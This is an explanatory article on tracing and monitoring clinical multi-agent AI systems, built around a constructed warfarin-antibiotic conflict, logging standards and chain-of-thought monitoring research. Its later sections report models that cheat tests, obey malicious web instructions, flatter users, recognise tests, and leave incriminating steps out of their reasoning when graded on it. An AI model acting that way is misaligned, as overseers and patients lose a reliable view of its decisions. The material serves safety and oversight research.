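# Tracing the actions and reasoning of clinical AI agents to catch conflicts before they reach patients

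## Clinical AI agents and how they come into conflict

A clinical AI agent is a large language model (a program that learns from text and produces text) that has tools, some permissions and a health-care task to carry out in several steps. While a chatbot returns one answer to one question, an agent may search a patient's record, run a dose calculator, read the result, search again and then draft an order. Hospitals and researchers are building systems in which several agents share the care of one patient. In these systems, two agents can each do something reasonable but together harm the patient, a hazard that a lone chatbot does not have. Preventing this requires watching the agents while they work and catching the conflict before an order or a message goes out.

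### Agents, multi-agent systems and orchestrators

The medical literature uses the word "agent" loosely. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four properties: it ran in a loop where earlier output shaped later steps, it called outside tools or databases, it kept a memory of the task, or it delegated work among several roles. Asking a general-purpose model a medical question did not qualify. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026), a primer for clinicians, distinguishes the model, which only generates text, from what it calls the harness, the ordinary software that runs the loop, passes on tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps the log. This distinction matters for safety because a model's sentence "start drug X" becomes an order only when the harness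 sends it to the ordering system, and someone can stop it at that point.

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task or discuss a case and produce a joint result. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic" to describe what a system can do (pursue a goal without constant prompting) and "multi-agent" to describe how its builders have arranged it. An orchestrator is the component that assigns work to the agents and combines their outputs.

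According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use a pipeline, in which each agent hands its output to the next. Another 36% use a supervising agent that delegates tasks and then combines the results, and 9% have several agents attempt the same task and pool their answers.

### What clinical agents do today

Xu and colleagues reviewed 223 studies of agents for diagnosis, triage, treatment planning, documentation, patient conversation and care coordination. Most of this research still uses benchmarks and controlled settings. Kantor writes that deployment in medicine has begun but gives no count of deployments.

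The most informative test of an orchestrator comes from Mount Sinai, a New York medical centre. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 small jobs of three kinds: finding a research abstract, extracting fields from a discharge note, and calculating a dose. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and all the tools. In the other, an orchestrator sent each job to a separate worker agent and collected the replies. Each worker had one tool and saw only its own job. A program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

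Pooled over four models, accuracy with the orchestrator fell from 90.6% on batches of five jobs to 65.3% on batches of eighty, while the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, the orchestrated version still scored 91.4% on batches of eighty and the single agent scored 33.9%. Part of the single agent's drop may come from failed runs rather than bad reasoning, since with two of the models many large batches failed early and returned no usable output. All four models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different with newer models.

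The experiment did not involve live care. The discharge notes came from a research archive of old hospital records, the dosing problems came from 20 templates, and Klang and colleagues describe the study as a test of scalability rather than of clinical decisions. But their explanation for the gain also describes how conflicts arise. They think each worker does better because it receives only the text that matters for a single decision. That worker therefore cannot tell when its decision clashes with another worker's. This did no harm in the experiment because the jobs were unrelated, but jobs that concern the same patient usually are related.

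A second system, described in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, looks for red flags, the warning signs that a headache has a dangerous underlying cause. Its developers tested it on clinical vignettes (short written cases), again without live patients. Dividing the work among agents reliably helped only when the prompts also contained clinical practice guidelines. When the prompts contained only the question, the multi-agent version did not always beat a single model that had the guidelines.

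*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a platform closer in scope to a whole hospital, with twelve agents for clinical, operational and financial work. One emergency visit triggers a chain of agents that handle triage, bed assignment, imaging, laboratory work, documentation, billing codes and the insurance claim. A critic agent checks each discharge summary before release for its clinical coherence, its billing codes and the completeness of its reconciled medication list. Clinicians had to make substantive corrections to these summaries 42% less often than to summaries from a single agent. The developers validated the workflows by end-to-end pathway testing, so the 42% is better read as a test result than as a finding from live care.

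In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the orchestrator called exactly the right set of agents for 113 of 120 test queries, most of which needed more than one agent. The paper states that this score measures routing, not the quality of the response. Even an orchestrator that routes well can merge answers that contradict each other.

### Five kinds of conflict

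Two agents are in conflict when their claims cannot both be true, or when their actions are unsafe or impossible to carry out together. At least five kinds of conflict are worth distinguishing because they require different checks to detect. The examples are invented.

- Contradictory facts: one agent lists a penicillin allergy and another writes "no known allergies".
- Actions that are unsafe together: a pain agent and a fever agent each order a product containing paracetamol, and the total exceeds the daily limit.
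- Incompatible goals: a bed-assignment agent schedules the patient to leave today while a cardiac agent schedules another night of observation.
- Action on outdated information: a dosing agent calculates from yesterday's kidney function after this morning's result has come back worse.
- Disagreement lost in a summary: one imaging agent reads a shadow on the lung as a scar, another as a possible tumour, and the summary mentions only the scar.

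Only some of these are visible in the final output. Anyone who reads the two allergy entries side by side can see the contradiction. Nobody can find the possible tumour by reading the summary, because the only evidence of it is in the exchange that the summary replaced. In the kidney example, the calculation may be correct but use an input that is a few hours too old. Those hours can matter because dosing rules change abruptly at set thresholds. For example, the US drug regulator, the FDA, publishes a label for injectable Bactrim, a brand of the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The label recommends half the usual dose when creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is between 15 and 30 millilitres a minute, and recommends against the drug below 15.

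Conflicts also arise between the tools within a single agent. Xu and colleagues list resolving conflicts among tool outputs as a major open problem for agents that read chest X-rays.

### A constructed example: warfarin and an antibiotic

The following case is constructed. It describes no real patient and no real system.

A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, is about to go home from hospital with a urinary tract infection. Three agents prepare the discharge. The infection agent prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The anticoagulation agent finds that the patient's international normalised ratio (INR), a standardised measure of clotting time, has been stable. It keeps the warfarin dose unchanged and books the next INR test for four weeks' time. (A higher INR means slower clotting and more risk of bleeding.) The discharge agent merges the two plans into one set of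 orders and one letter to the patient.

Each plan is acceptable on its own. The antibiotic is a standard treatment for urinary tract infection. The warfarin manufacturer Taro (2022) advises an INR test every one to four weeks once the patient is stable, so testing at four weeks is at the long end of normal practice. The discharge agent has left nothing out.

The plans are dangerous together. Warfarin blocks the enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the body needs to make several clotting factors. The liver clears warfarin partly through another enzyme, CYP2C9. Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, so warfarin can build up even if the dose stays the same. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe another likely mechanism in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*: the antibiotic also kills gut bacteria that produce vitamin K.

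Vega and colleagues collect several observational studies of the result. In one, older warfarin users who took the combination had 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding. An infection might itself make bleeding more likely, which could distort observational figures like this one. Another of the studies partly addresses this problem by comparing antibiotics with each other. It found that the odds of bleeding in the upper gut with the combination were 2.8 times those with amoxicillin or ampicillin.

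An INR test at the four-week appointment would come after most of the danger had passed. In a study of hospital admissions for gastrointestinal bleeding after the prescription, the odds ratio was 1.46 in the first five days, 2.54 on days 6 to 10, 2.04 on days 11 to 15 and 1.18 on days 16 to 20, by which point the confidence interval included no effect. The day 28 result might well be normal, and the record would then contain no sign that anything had gone wrong.

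The combination does not have to be forbidden outright. Malone, Horn and colleagues advise in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim* that more frequent INR tests and changes to the warfarin dose may be necessary. The advice in the FDA's Bactrim label is slightly inconsistent, since the general text says to avoid drugs that CYP2C9 breaks down, but the warfarin entry says to monitor clotting. The merged plan fails by either standard because it includes the antibiotic without an early test. An INR test in the first week, or a different antibiotic, would resolve the conflict at almost no cost.

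The case falls under more than one of the five kinds. The two orders are unsafe together, and the anticoagulation agent also acted on a medication list that went out of date when the infection agent prescribed. Any pharmacist knows this interaction, but a completeness check could still miss it. The critic agent on the twelve-agent platform checks, among other things, that the medication list is complete, and the discharge summary would pass that check because it lists both drugs.

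### How an early error spreads

Suppose instead that the error starts one step earlier, when a record-reading agent summarises the chart for the others and leaves warfarin off the list of current drugs, perhaps because an outside clinic manages it and the entry is on a different page. The infection agent, which this time does check for interactions, compares its antibiotic with the list, finds nothing and writes "no significant interactions". The discharge agent receives that sentence as a finding. When the anticoagulation plan arrives, the file already records that interactions have been checked. The omission has led to an assurance of safety, so none of the later agents has any reason to go back to the chart.

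Kantor argues that agents differ most from chatbots in how their errors spread. A chatbot's false statement appears on the screen, where a clinician can catch it. When an orchestrator acts on a false statement, the error goes into queries, documents and orders, each of which becomes input for something else. Xie and colleagues found the same concern in their review of 21 articles, which describe errors that cascade through downstream agents and produce failures that nobody can trace to a single component. Both papers rely more on argument than on measurement. They are also in tension with Klang and colleagues' claim that an orchestrator with single-tool workers leaves a clear audit trail because the system can log and replay every call. Which view is right for a given system depends largely on what it records.

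Some experiments are relevant to this mechanism, but all of them used benchmarks or old records. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026), safeguards inside the agents filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations (statements with no basis in fact or in the input). About one in ten still got through, and hallucinations remained prevalent in the results.

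*MedAgentBoard* (2025) compared single models with multi-agent frameworks on automating clinical data work. On one modelling task, the single model returned no result half the time. OpenManus, a multi-agent framework, returned no result in only 8.33% of cases, but it was correct in only 41.67% and returned a result that was not fully correct in the remaining half. In a chain of agents, a flawed result can go straight to the next agent, whereas a missing one stops the work and someone notices.

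*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports the finding most relevant to the warfarin case. The study used 2,400 real past cases of abdominal disease and split diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing among possible diagnoses. A system built from the best-performing component for each stage gathered information well (85.5% accuracy) but reached the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a top multi-agent system whose components had not been picked this way. The drop in final accuracy does not show where each case went wrong, so handovers may not explain every error. The result does show that a hospital cannot conclude that a system is good just because each agent did well when tested separately.

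### What a monitor should rely on

The system as a whole therefore needs a monitor, which is any program, model or person that examines the stored record of the agents' steps while the system runs and can raise an alarm or stop an action. On one view, the monitor should rely on the agents' stated reasoning, which is the reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer, because a bad plan may show up there before any order exists. On another, it should rely on an auditor agent, a separate language model that reads the agents' exchanges without taking part and looks for disagreements they missed or dropped. A more sceptical view is that it should rely on gates, which are checks against rules and the patient's record that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect, whatever the agents wrote about it.

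## Recording what an agent did and said

These monitors all depend on a record of the agents' work. An auditor agent cannot find a dropped disagreement if nobody stored the discussion. A gate can block an order without knowing its history, but the pharmacist who resolves the problem will want to know which agent proposed the drug and what it had read. An agent's trajectory is the ordered sequence of what it read, wrote, called and received, and the trace is the stored version, with times and identifiers.

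### Steps and fields

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a trajectory as an ordered sequence of steps (s₁, …, s_N). Each step sₜ = (aₜ, τₜ, αₜ, ωₜ) consists of the agent that acted, its thought (the reasoning it wrote down), its action (usually a call to a tool) and its observation (what the tool returned). The paper presents this definition for agents that look after industrial equipment, but it also applies to medicine.

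The order of steps matters because it determines what an agent could have known at each one. The evidence at step t consists of the observations from steps 1 to t−1. Badave and colleagues count a thought or action as a hallucination if this evidence does not support it, if it breaks the task's instructions, or if it falls outside the agent's role.

For clinical use, the record of each step needs at least these fields:

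- the agent's identity and role
- the full prompt, including any text that other agents passed on
- the response word for word
- the tool call with its arguments, such as drug, dose and date
- the result that the tool returned
- the time
- the parent step or steps, meaning those whose output this step used
- the version of the patient data that the agent read

An agent's role is easy to leave out of the record, but some faults can't be detected without it. For example, a discharge agent might change a warfarin dose to the right amount even though dosing is outside its role. Reviewers also need to compare the record with the workflow the agents should have followed, because they can't spot a missing step unless they know it was required. In the industrial traces, 38.5% of the failures were procedural, meaning that an agent skipped, reordered or made up a required step.

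Without the data version, a trace of the earlier kidney-function example would contain a correct calculation and no sign of trouble.

### The warfarin discharge as a trace

The table below sets out the constructed warfarin case in this form, shortened to eight steps. The times, version numbers and wording are invented.

| Step | Agent | Parent | Stated reasoning | Action and result | Data version |
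|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 09:00 | Orchestrator | none | The infection and the warfarin each need a plan before discharge. | Assigns one task to the infection agent and one to the anticoagulation agent | none read |
| 2, 09:01 | Anticoagulation | 1 | Other drugs may affect warfarin. | Reads the medication list: warfarin, no antibiotic | medication list, v12 |
| 3, 09:02 | Infection | 1 | The culture should guide the choice. | Reads the urine culture: sensitive to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | culture report, v1 |
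| 4, 09:03 | Infection | 3 | This is a standard treatment and the bacteria are sensitive to it. | Drafts the antibiotic order, which the ordering system adds to the medication list | creates medication list, v13 |
| 5, 09:04 | Anticoagulation | 2 | The dose depends on recent clotting tests. | Reads past INR results: stable | INR results, v8 |
| **6, 09:05: conflict first visible** | Anticoagulation | 2, 5 | The INR is stable and no other drug interacts. | Keeps the warfarin dose and books the next INR test in four weeks | relies on medication list, v12 |
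| 7, 09:07 | Discharge | 4, 6 | Both plans are complete. | Merges them into one set of orders and one letter | none read |
| 8, 09:08 | Discharge | 7 | The documents are ready. | Submits the orders and the letter for release | none read |

A monitor that reads both branches could raise a warning as early as step 4, because by then the trace contains both the warfarin from step 2 and the new antibiotic. But at that point the anticoagulation agent could still book an early INR test. The two agents' actions become unsafe together only at step 6, when the anticoagulation agent books a late test.

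The anticoagulation agent could not have detected the conflict from what it had received by step 6. That step's parents are steps 2 and 5, and neither mentions an antibiotic. Only a reader of both branches can see the conflict, two steps before the orders leave the system.

A cruder clue is in the last column, where step 6 relies on version 12 of the medication list although version 13 has existed for two minutes. A program can detect this by comparing version numbers, with no knowledge of pharmacology. But the comparison doesn't show whether the change matters, so a monitor that relied on it alone would probably raise far too many alarms on a busy ward.

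### Following a claim back to its source

The parent column links the eight rows into a graph. The infection agent's steps form one branch, the anticoagulation agent's steps form another, and the branches join at step 7. To find which agent introduced a claim, a monitor starts at the step where the claim appears in the final output and checks that step's parents. If a parent's text contains the claim, the monitor checks the parents of that step too. It stops when it reaches a step where the agent's thought or action contains the claim but nothing the agent received does. If the claim appears in a tool result instead, it came from the chart or another outside source.

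This works less well for omissions. In the variant where the chart summary leaves out warfarin, a search for the source of "no significant interactions" correctly identifies the infection agent as the writer, but the error began one step earlier, when the record-reading agent omitted warfarin. To find that omission, a monitor has to compare the summary with the chart pages that the record-reading agent received, so the trace must contain those pages or an exact reference to them. If the agent never opened the page that mentions warfarin, this comparison won't reveal the omission, and the only remaining clue is the list of pages it did open.

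The definition from Badave and colleagues helps separate these faults. Their evidence set contains every earlier observation by any agent, because each agent in their industrial system can in principle read the whole shared log. By that definition, "no significant interactions" contradicts the evidence if any agent had opened the right page. Clinical agents often see much less than the whole log. In the Mount Sinai experiment, each worker saw only its own job. A monitor for such agents needs two evidence sets, one for everything the system has read and one for what the particular agent received. A claim that fits the agent's evidence but contradicts the system's points to a bad handover rather than bad reasoning.

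All of this depends on a reliable way to judge whether a claim follows from its inputs, and it is doubtful that one exists yet. Badave and colleagues collected 225 trajectories from sensor and maintenance tasks. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 68.3% of them, while a language model acting as judge found one in 79.1%. Agreement between the two was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.456, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best classifier the team trained on the traces scored 0.689 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single yes-or-no flag for whether the run's reasoning was clear and justified scored 0.908, but the benchmark software set that flag at the end of each run, too late to stop a step in the middle. The study is small and involved no patients, so its figures can only suggest how hard the task would be in clinical use.

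### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If a hospital buys agents from several vendors and each vendor names the fields in its records differently, nobody can join the records into one graph. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software monitoring data, has been drafting a shared vocabulary for generative AI.

The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a top span records the invocation of an agent, with a child span for each model call and each tool use. A span's parent is the operation that called it, whereas a step's parent in the warfarin table is the step whose output the agent used. If an orchestrator calls three agents in turn, all three are its children, and the tree alone does not show which agent used which other agent's output. A span also has only one parent, so the tree cannot record both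 parents of step 7. OpenTelemetry supports links between spans for such cases, but developers have to add them.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names many of the fields that a clinical record needs, including the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the model and the data source. When an agent is invoked, however, only the kind of operation and the model's provider are always required, while the agent's identifier is required only "if applicable". The data-source field identifies where the agent searched but not which version it found, so a hospital would have to add its own field for the version.

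The larger problem is that traces leave out content by default. Prompts and system instructions are opt-in fields. *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the standard settings omit prompt text and tool arguments because these can contain sensitive data, and keep only details such as model names, durations and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, shows that a developer can switch on recording for one common toolkit with a single line of code, but has to enable the capture of prompts and answers separately. Under the standard settings, the warfarin trace would be a set of timed spans without the words "warfarin" or "trimethoprim". Engineers could use it to find out why the discharge took eight minutes, but not to catch the conflict.

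The vocabulary is also unfinished. In June 2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions into their own repository, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, links to it. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found that it was still in "Development" status and had no official release. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing model traffic, but his advice is cautious. He recommends using the conventions now, pinning the version and testing what the software emits.

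Field names can differ even between products whose makers claim to follow the conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026 by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reviews the toolkits that developers use to produce these records. Some convert the standard names into their own. One stores every value as text, including numbers. Another records tool calls as details on the parent span instead of creating child spans, so a monitor that looks for orders among the tool spans would find none. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message, and that a single layer that does not comply can break the whole chain. The lack of an error message is worrying for a hospital, because a monitor that receives no orders looks the same as one that has found no conflicts. Groves's ranking of the toolkits is openly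 personal, and some have probably improved since.

### A clinical log

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) describes Healink, a clinical system with built-in structured logging. Healink answers questions from patients who already have a diagnosis and a prescription. It has four agents. A router sends emergencies to a human clinician. A dialogue agent rewrites the patient's question and later writes the answer. A memory agent checks the question against the patient's stored profile and prescriptions, and a retrieval agent looks for evidence in hospital protocols, medical literature and similar past cases.

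The software that coordinates these agents logs every transition between agents, every constraint it applies, every retrieval of evidence and every safety flag. Each answer also comes with an evidence chain, in which each entry contains the type of source, an identifier, a quotation or extracted data, and a grade for the strength of the evidence. The quotation partly substitutes for a version number, because it preserves the text the agent read even if a doctor changes the prescription the next day. The list of logged events does not include full prompts or the agents' stated reasoning, so a reviewer might see which evidence an agent retrieved but not how the agent interpreted it.

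The design also suggests that a reviewer should look for conflicts at the point in the log where the dialogue agent composes the answer. Only that step combines general evidence with the patient's own constraints, because the memory agent and the retrieval agent work in parallel, and the retrieval agent searches using the rewritten question, not the patient's profile. The two warfarin plans were similarly combined only at the merge.

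Guan and colleagues tested Healink's answers on 400 real follow-up questions collected retrospectively from Chinese clinics. On a separate set of 85 cases, sixteen physicians scored replies without knowing who or what had written them. Healink's replies scored between 4.62 and 4.93 out of 6, depending on the underlying model, compared with 4.33 for the replies physicians had originally sent. Those physicians were handling 40 to 60 such questions per shift, which helps explain why their replies were less complete. When the team removed the evidence chain, Healink's answers covered slightly less of what the physicians had written, scoring 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale.

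These results concern the quality of answers. The study did not test whether a reviewer or a program could use the log to catch an error before the patient read it. Guan and colleagues have started a randomised trial, but it compares readmissions, pharmacy refills and patient satisfaction, so it may not settle that question either.

### What a trace leaves out

A recorder captures only what passes through it. Many organisations put theirs in a gateway, a program through which agents send requests to models and tools. Wang points out that a gateway's record is incomplete because it misses planning, retrieval and tool use inside the agent's own software, as well as calls that bypass the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) finds the same limit in programs that check agents' actions, which can check only the actions that pass through the point where they sit. A hospital can look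 for gaps by comparing the trace with the ordering system's own log. If the log contains an order with no matching step in the trace, the recorder missed something.

Privacy also limits what the record can hold. The fields most useful for finding a conflict (the prompt, the response, the tool arguments and the results) also contain the patient's diagnoses and drugs. A full trace in effect duplicates parts of the chart, often in a system that engineers and outside vendors can open. Wang advises organisations to decide in advance which environments may capture content, what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

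Some designs ease the tension between privacy and detection. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow software to store content as an event separate from the main trace, so a hospital could give engineers the timings and only clinical reviewers the text. Healink encrypts the fields that identify patients when it stores them. A trace can also point to a numbered version of a chart entry and leave the text in the chart, provided that the chart system keeps old versions. (To protect the record from later alteration, some designers propose tamper-evident ledgers.) None of this helps if the hospital strips out the drug names before the monitor reads the trace, so the monitor has to run where the clinical content is, even if only a reduced record leaves the hospital.

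The trace may also lack the model's reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it and others return none. No recording format can fix this. Wang notes that even perfect use of the conventions does not expose reasoning that the provider hides. The trace may still include the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, which indicates the length of the reasoning but not its content. In a system that combines models from several providers, the logs may contain full reasoning for one agent and none for another.

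The warfarin table gives an idea of the cost. Without the column for stated reasoning, the conflict at step 6 is still visible, because the antibiotic order, the warfarin and the late test all appear among the actions and results. The messages that agents send each other also survive, since these pass through the surrounding software whatever the provider hides. But the explanation is gone. The anticoagulation agent wrote that no other drug interacts, which suggests that it considered interactions and had an old list, so the remedy is to make it read the list again. Without that sentence, a reviewer could just as well conclude that the agent does not know about the interaction, and might replace the model when the fault lay in the timing. (Whether such sentences reflect how a model really reached its answer is a further question, even when the log is complete.)

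A summary of an agent's reasoning can be more misleading than an empty field, because it looks like a reasoning log and the reader cannot tell what it omits. For example, a summary of the anticoagulation agent's reasoning might contain only "INR stable, continue current dose", with no mention of interactions. A trace should therefore label each piece of reasoning as full text, summary or absent, because finding no problems in a summary is much weaker evidence than finding none in the original.

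## The case for monitoring the stated reasoning

Some mistakes are much easier to find in an agent's stated reasoning than in its final output. In a hypothetical case, a discharge agent reads an old clinic note about a rash that appeared during a course of amoxicillin. It writes in its reasoning, "the rash was probably viral, so leave it out," and enters "no known allergies" on the discharge form. The form looks the same as one for a patient who has never reacted to a drug. A check against the coded allergy list would also miss the problem, because nobody coded the rash. But anyone who reads the reasoning before the form goes out can see that the agent decided to omit the rash.

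A clinician can also judge that decision on its merits without knowing how language models work, because the sentence is in plain language and concerns medicine. Rashes during a course of amoxicillin are often viral, so the clinician might agree with the agent or want the rash on the form anyway.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the general case for monitoring a model's stated reasoning. It cites earlier experiments in which models that cheated, manipulated data or obeyed malicious instructions on a website often wrote openly that they were doing so. Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers notice when tests were broken and when models had realised they were being tested. Korbak and colleagues expect a reasoning monitor to miss some misbehaviour,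 and they recommend using it in addition to other safeguards.

### How a monitor reads a reasoning log

The monitor is usually a second language model, because agents write more than people have time to read. In the constructed warfarin case, the software might hold the anticoagulation agent's proposed action at step 6 and send the monitor that action, the agent's reasoning ("the INR is stable and no other drug interacts") and the current medication list. It would also send a fixed question asking whether the agent relies on any statement about this patient that the record contradicts. The monitor would compare the reasoning with the list, find the new antibiotic and return a score, say 88 out of 100, along with the suspect sentence.

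The software then compares the score with a threshold, which the hospital would have chosen by running the monitor on old logs that clinicians had labelled. A lower threshold catches more faults but interrupts more harmless work. If the score is above the threshold, the software can block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. The right threshold depends on how much time and effort the response takes. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again. Here the easiest response is for the software to make the agent reread the medication list, and to call a pharmacist only if the plan stays the same.

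If the monitor received only the anticoagulation agent's log, it would miss the antibiotic, as the agent did. The monitor also needs the other agent's log or the current chart.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a more capable monitor can infer more from the same text. Faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires the log to reflect the process that produced the answer.

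A log can be useful to a monitor without meeting that standard. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. The log is incomplete, but any monitor that knows the fact can follow the calculation. (This team works at OpenAI and is not the one that built Healink.)

For example, a dosing agent might write "creatinine clearance 12, so half the usual dose" for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Although the agent has left out the dosing rule, a pharmacist who knows the label will still see the error, because the label recommends against the drug when clearance is that low. The line would be just as useful if the model had settled on the half dose before writing it and added the reason afterwards, because the dose is dangerous at that clearance however the agent chose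 it.

According to Guan and colleagues, a log can be inadequate for monitoring because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot interpret it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy way to track both problems. An ordinary language model grades the reasoning for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer).

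*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated a model's written reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable. This assumes the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, and experiments on medical models give reasons to doubt that. Monitoring doesn't require so strong a claim, so it could be justified even if this one is false.

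### The necessity argument

A monitor can only use what the agent writes down, so there has to be some reason to expect the important parts to be there. Korbak and colleagues give two. Models have to think out loud on some tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to, though that tendency could disappear with the next model.

The second reason follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token at a time. For each token, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token, which becomes input for the next pass. If a task needs a chain of dependent steps too long for one pass, the chain has to run through the written text, much as a person multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper writes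 down intermediate results.

So when a task is hard enough, the text must contain some of the information that the model is using. The text could still be unreadable, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human text and tend to use words as people do. The text may also leave out some of the reasoning. A model could write out the harmless steps and omit an incriminating one, if that step was easy enough to do without writing it down.

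METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took mathematics questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as an email thread with a riddle whose solution was four less than the answer. METR estimated how likely the model was to solve each clue without writing anything, and counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if the probability was 1% or less.

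METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of them, and METR suspects that even those may be labelling errors. Models were much less reliable at admitting they had used a clue. METR illustrates the difference with a made-up log in which a model claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model lies about where it got the calculation, but a reader can still work out the clue, "7 + 8 * 2", from the arithmetic.

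METR then asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to decide whether the first model had used a clue. It gave o3 the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. As a detector, o3 caught 99.3% of the runs in which the first model used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those in which it did not. It still caught about 99% when the clue was easy enough for the first model to use without writing anything about it.

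These figures are impressive, but a 3.8% false-alarm rate would matter in a hospital. Suppose one log in a hundred contained a real conflict and the detector performed as well as in METR's test. Out of 1,000 logs, it would catch all or nearly all of the 10 conflicts and raise about 38 false alarms, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it tested three models from 2025 on mathematics.

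A more basic problem in medicine is that the necessity argument applies best to harms that take a lot of reasoning, such as a planned deception. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions take little. Many clinical errors are of this kind, since an agent can copy an old dose or skip a line in the chart without reasoning through any steps. In the warfarin case, the anticoagulation agent wrote that no other drug interacted, but it did not have to. The argument probably does apply to a plan that has to balance poor kidney function against several interacting drugs, because an agent would struggle to reach a sensible dose without working it out in writing.

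### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 study covers far more kinds of behaviour than METR's, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its own tests. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third group, researchers change the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer.

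OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which in its basic form is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every real case but scores 0. METR's detector would score about 0.96.

The tests that change the prompt need an extra step, because a model might have given the same answer anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent recommends an antibiotic in 6 of 30 runs, but recommends one in 24 of 30 when the prompt adds that the patient believes antibiotics will help. The opinion raises the rate from p₀ = 0.2 to p₁ = 0.8, so its effect is p₁ − p₀ = 0.6. Dividing by p₁ gives 0.75, so the opinion accounts for about 18 of the 24 recommendations. A monitor can't fairly be expected to find the opinion's influence in the other 6.

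When effects are small, chance can make an opinion look influential even if it isn't, and the monitor then loses marks for not flagging an influence that didn't exist. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this kind of noise had produced an apparent fall in monitorability late in one model's training. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and score the monitor on the rest.

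In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, mostly because of what it wrote in its reasoning about the question rather than in its reply. A hospital's monitor could therefore question an agent before calling a pharmacist.

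However, monitorability was very low on one test, which measured whether models tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. As in METR's study, the monitor watched one agent's work rather than two agents whose plans might clash.

### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward from a grader, which may be a program or another model. The grader normally judges the answer without seeing the reasoning. This looks like a missed opportunity, since a grader that read the reasoning could penalise bad intentions directly.

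The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking a forbidden shortcut, or by still taking it but not writing about it. The grader would reward both equally, and the second may be easier to learn. OpenAI compares the reasoning to private thought, which nobody punishes, and Guan and colleagues write that the company aims to avoid strong training pressure on the model's reasoning.

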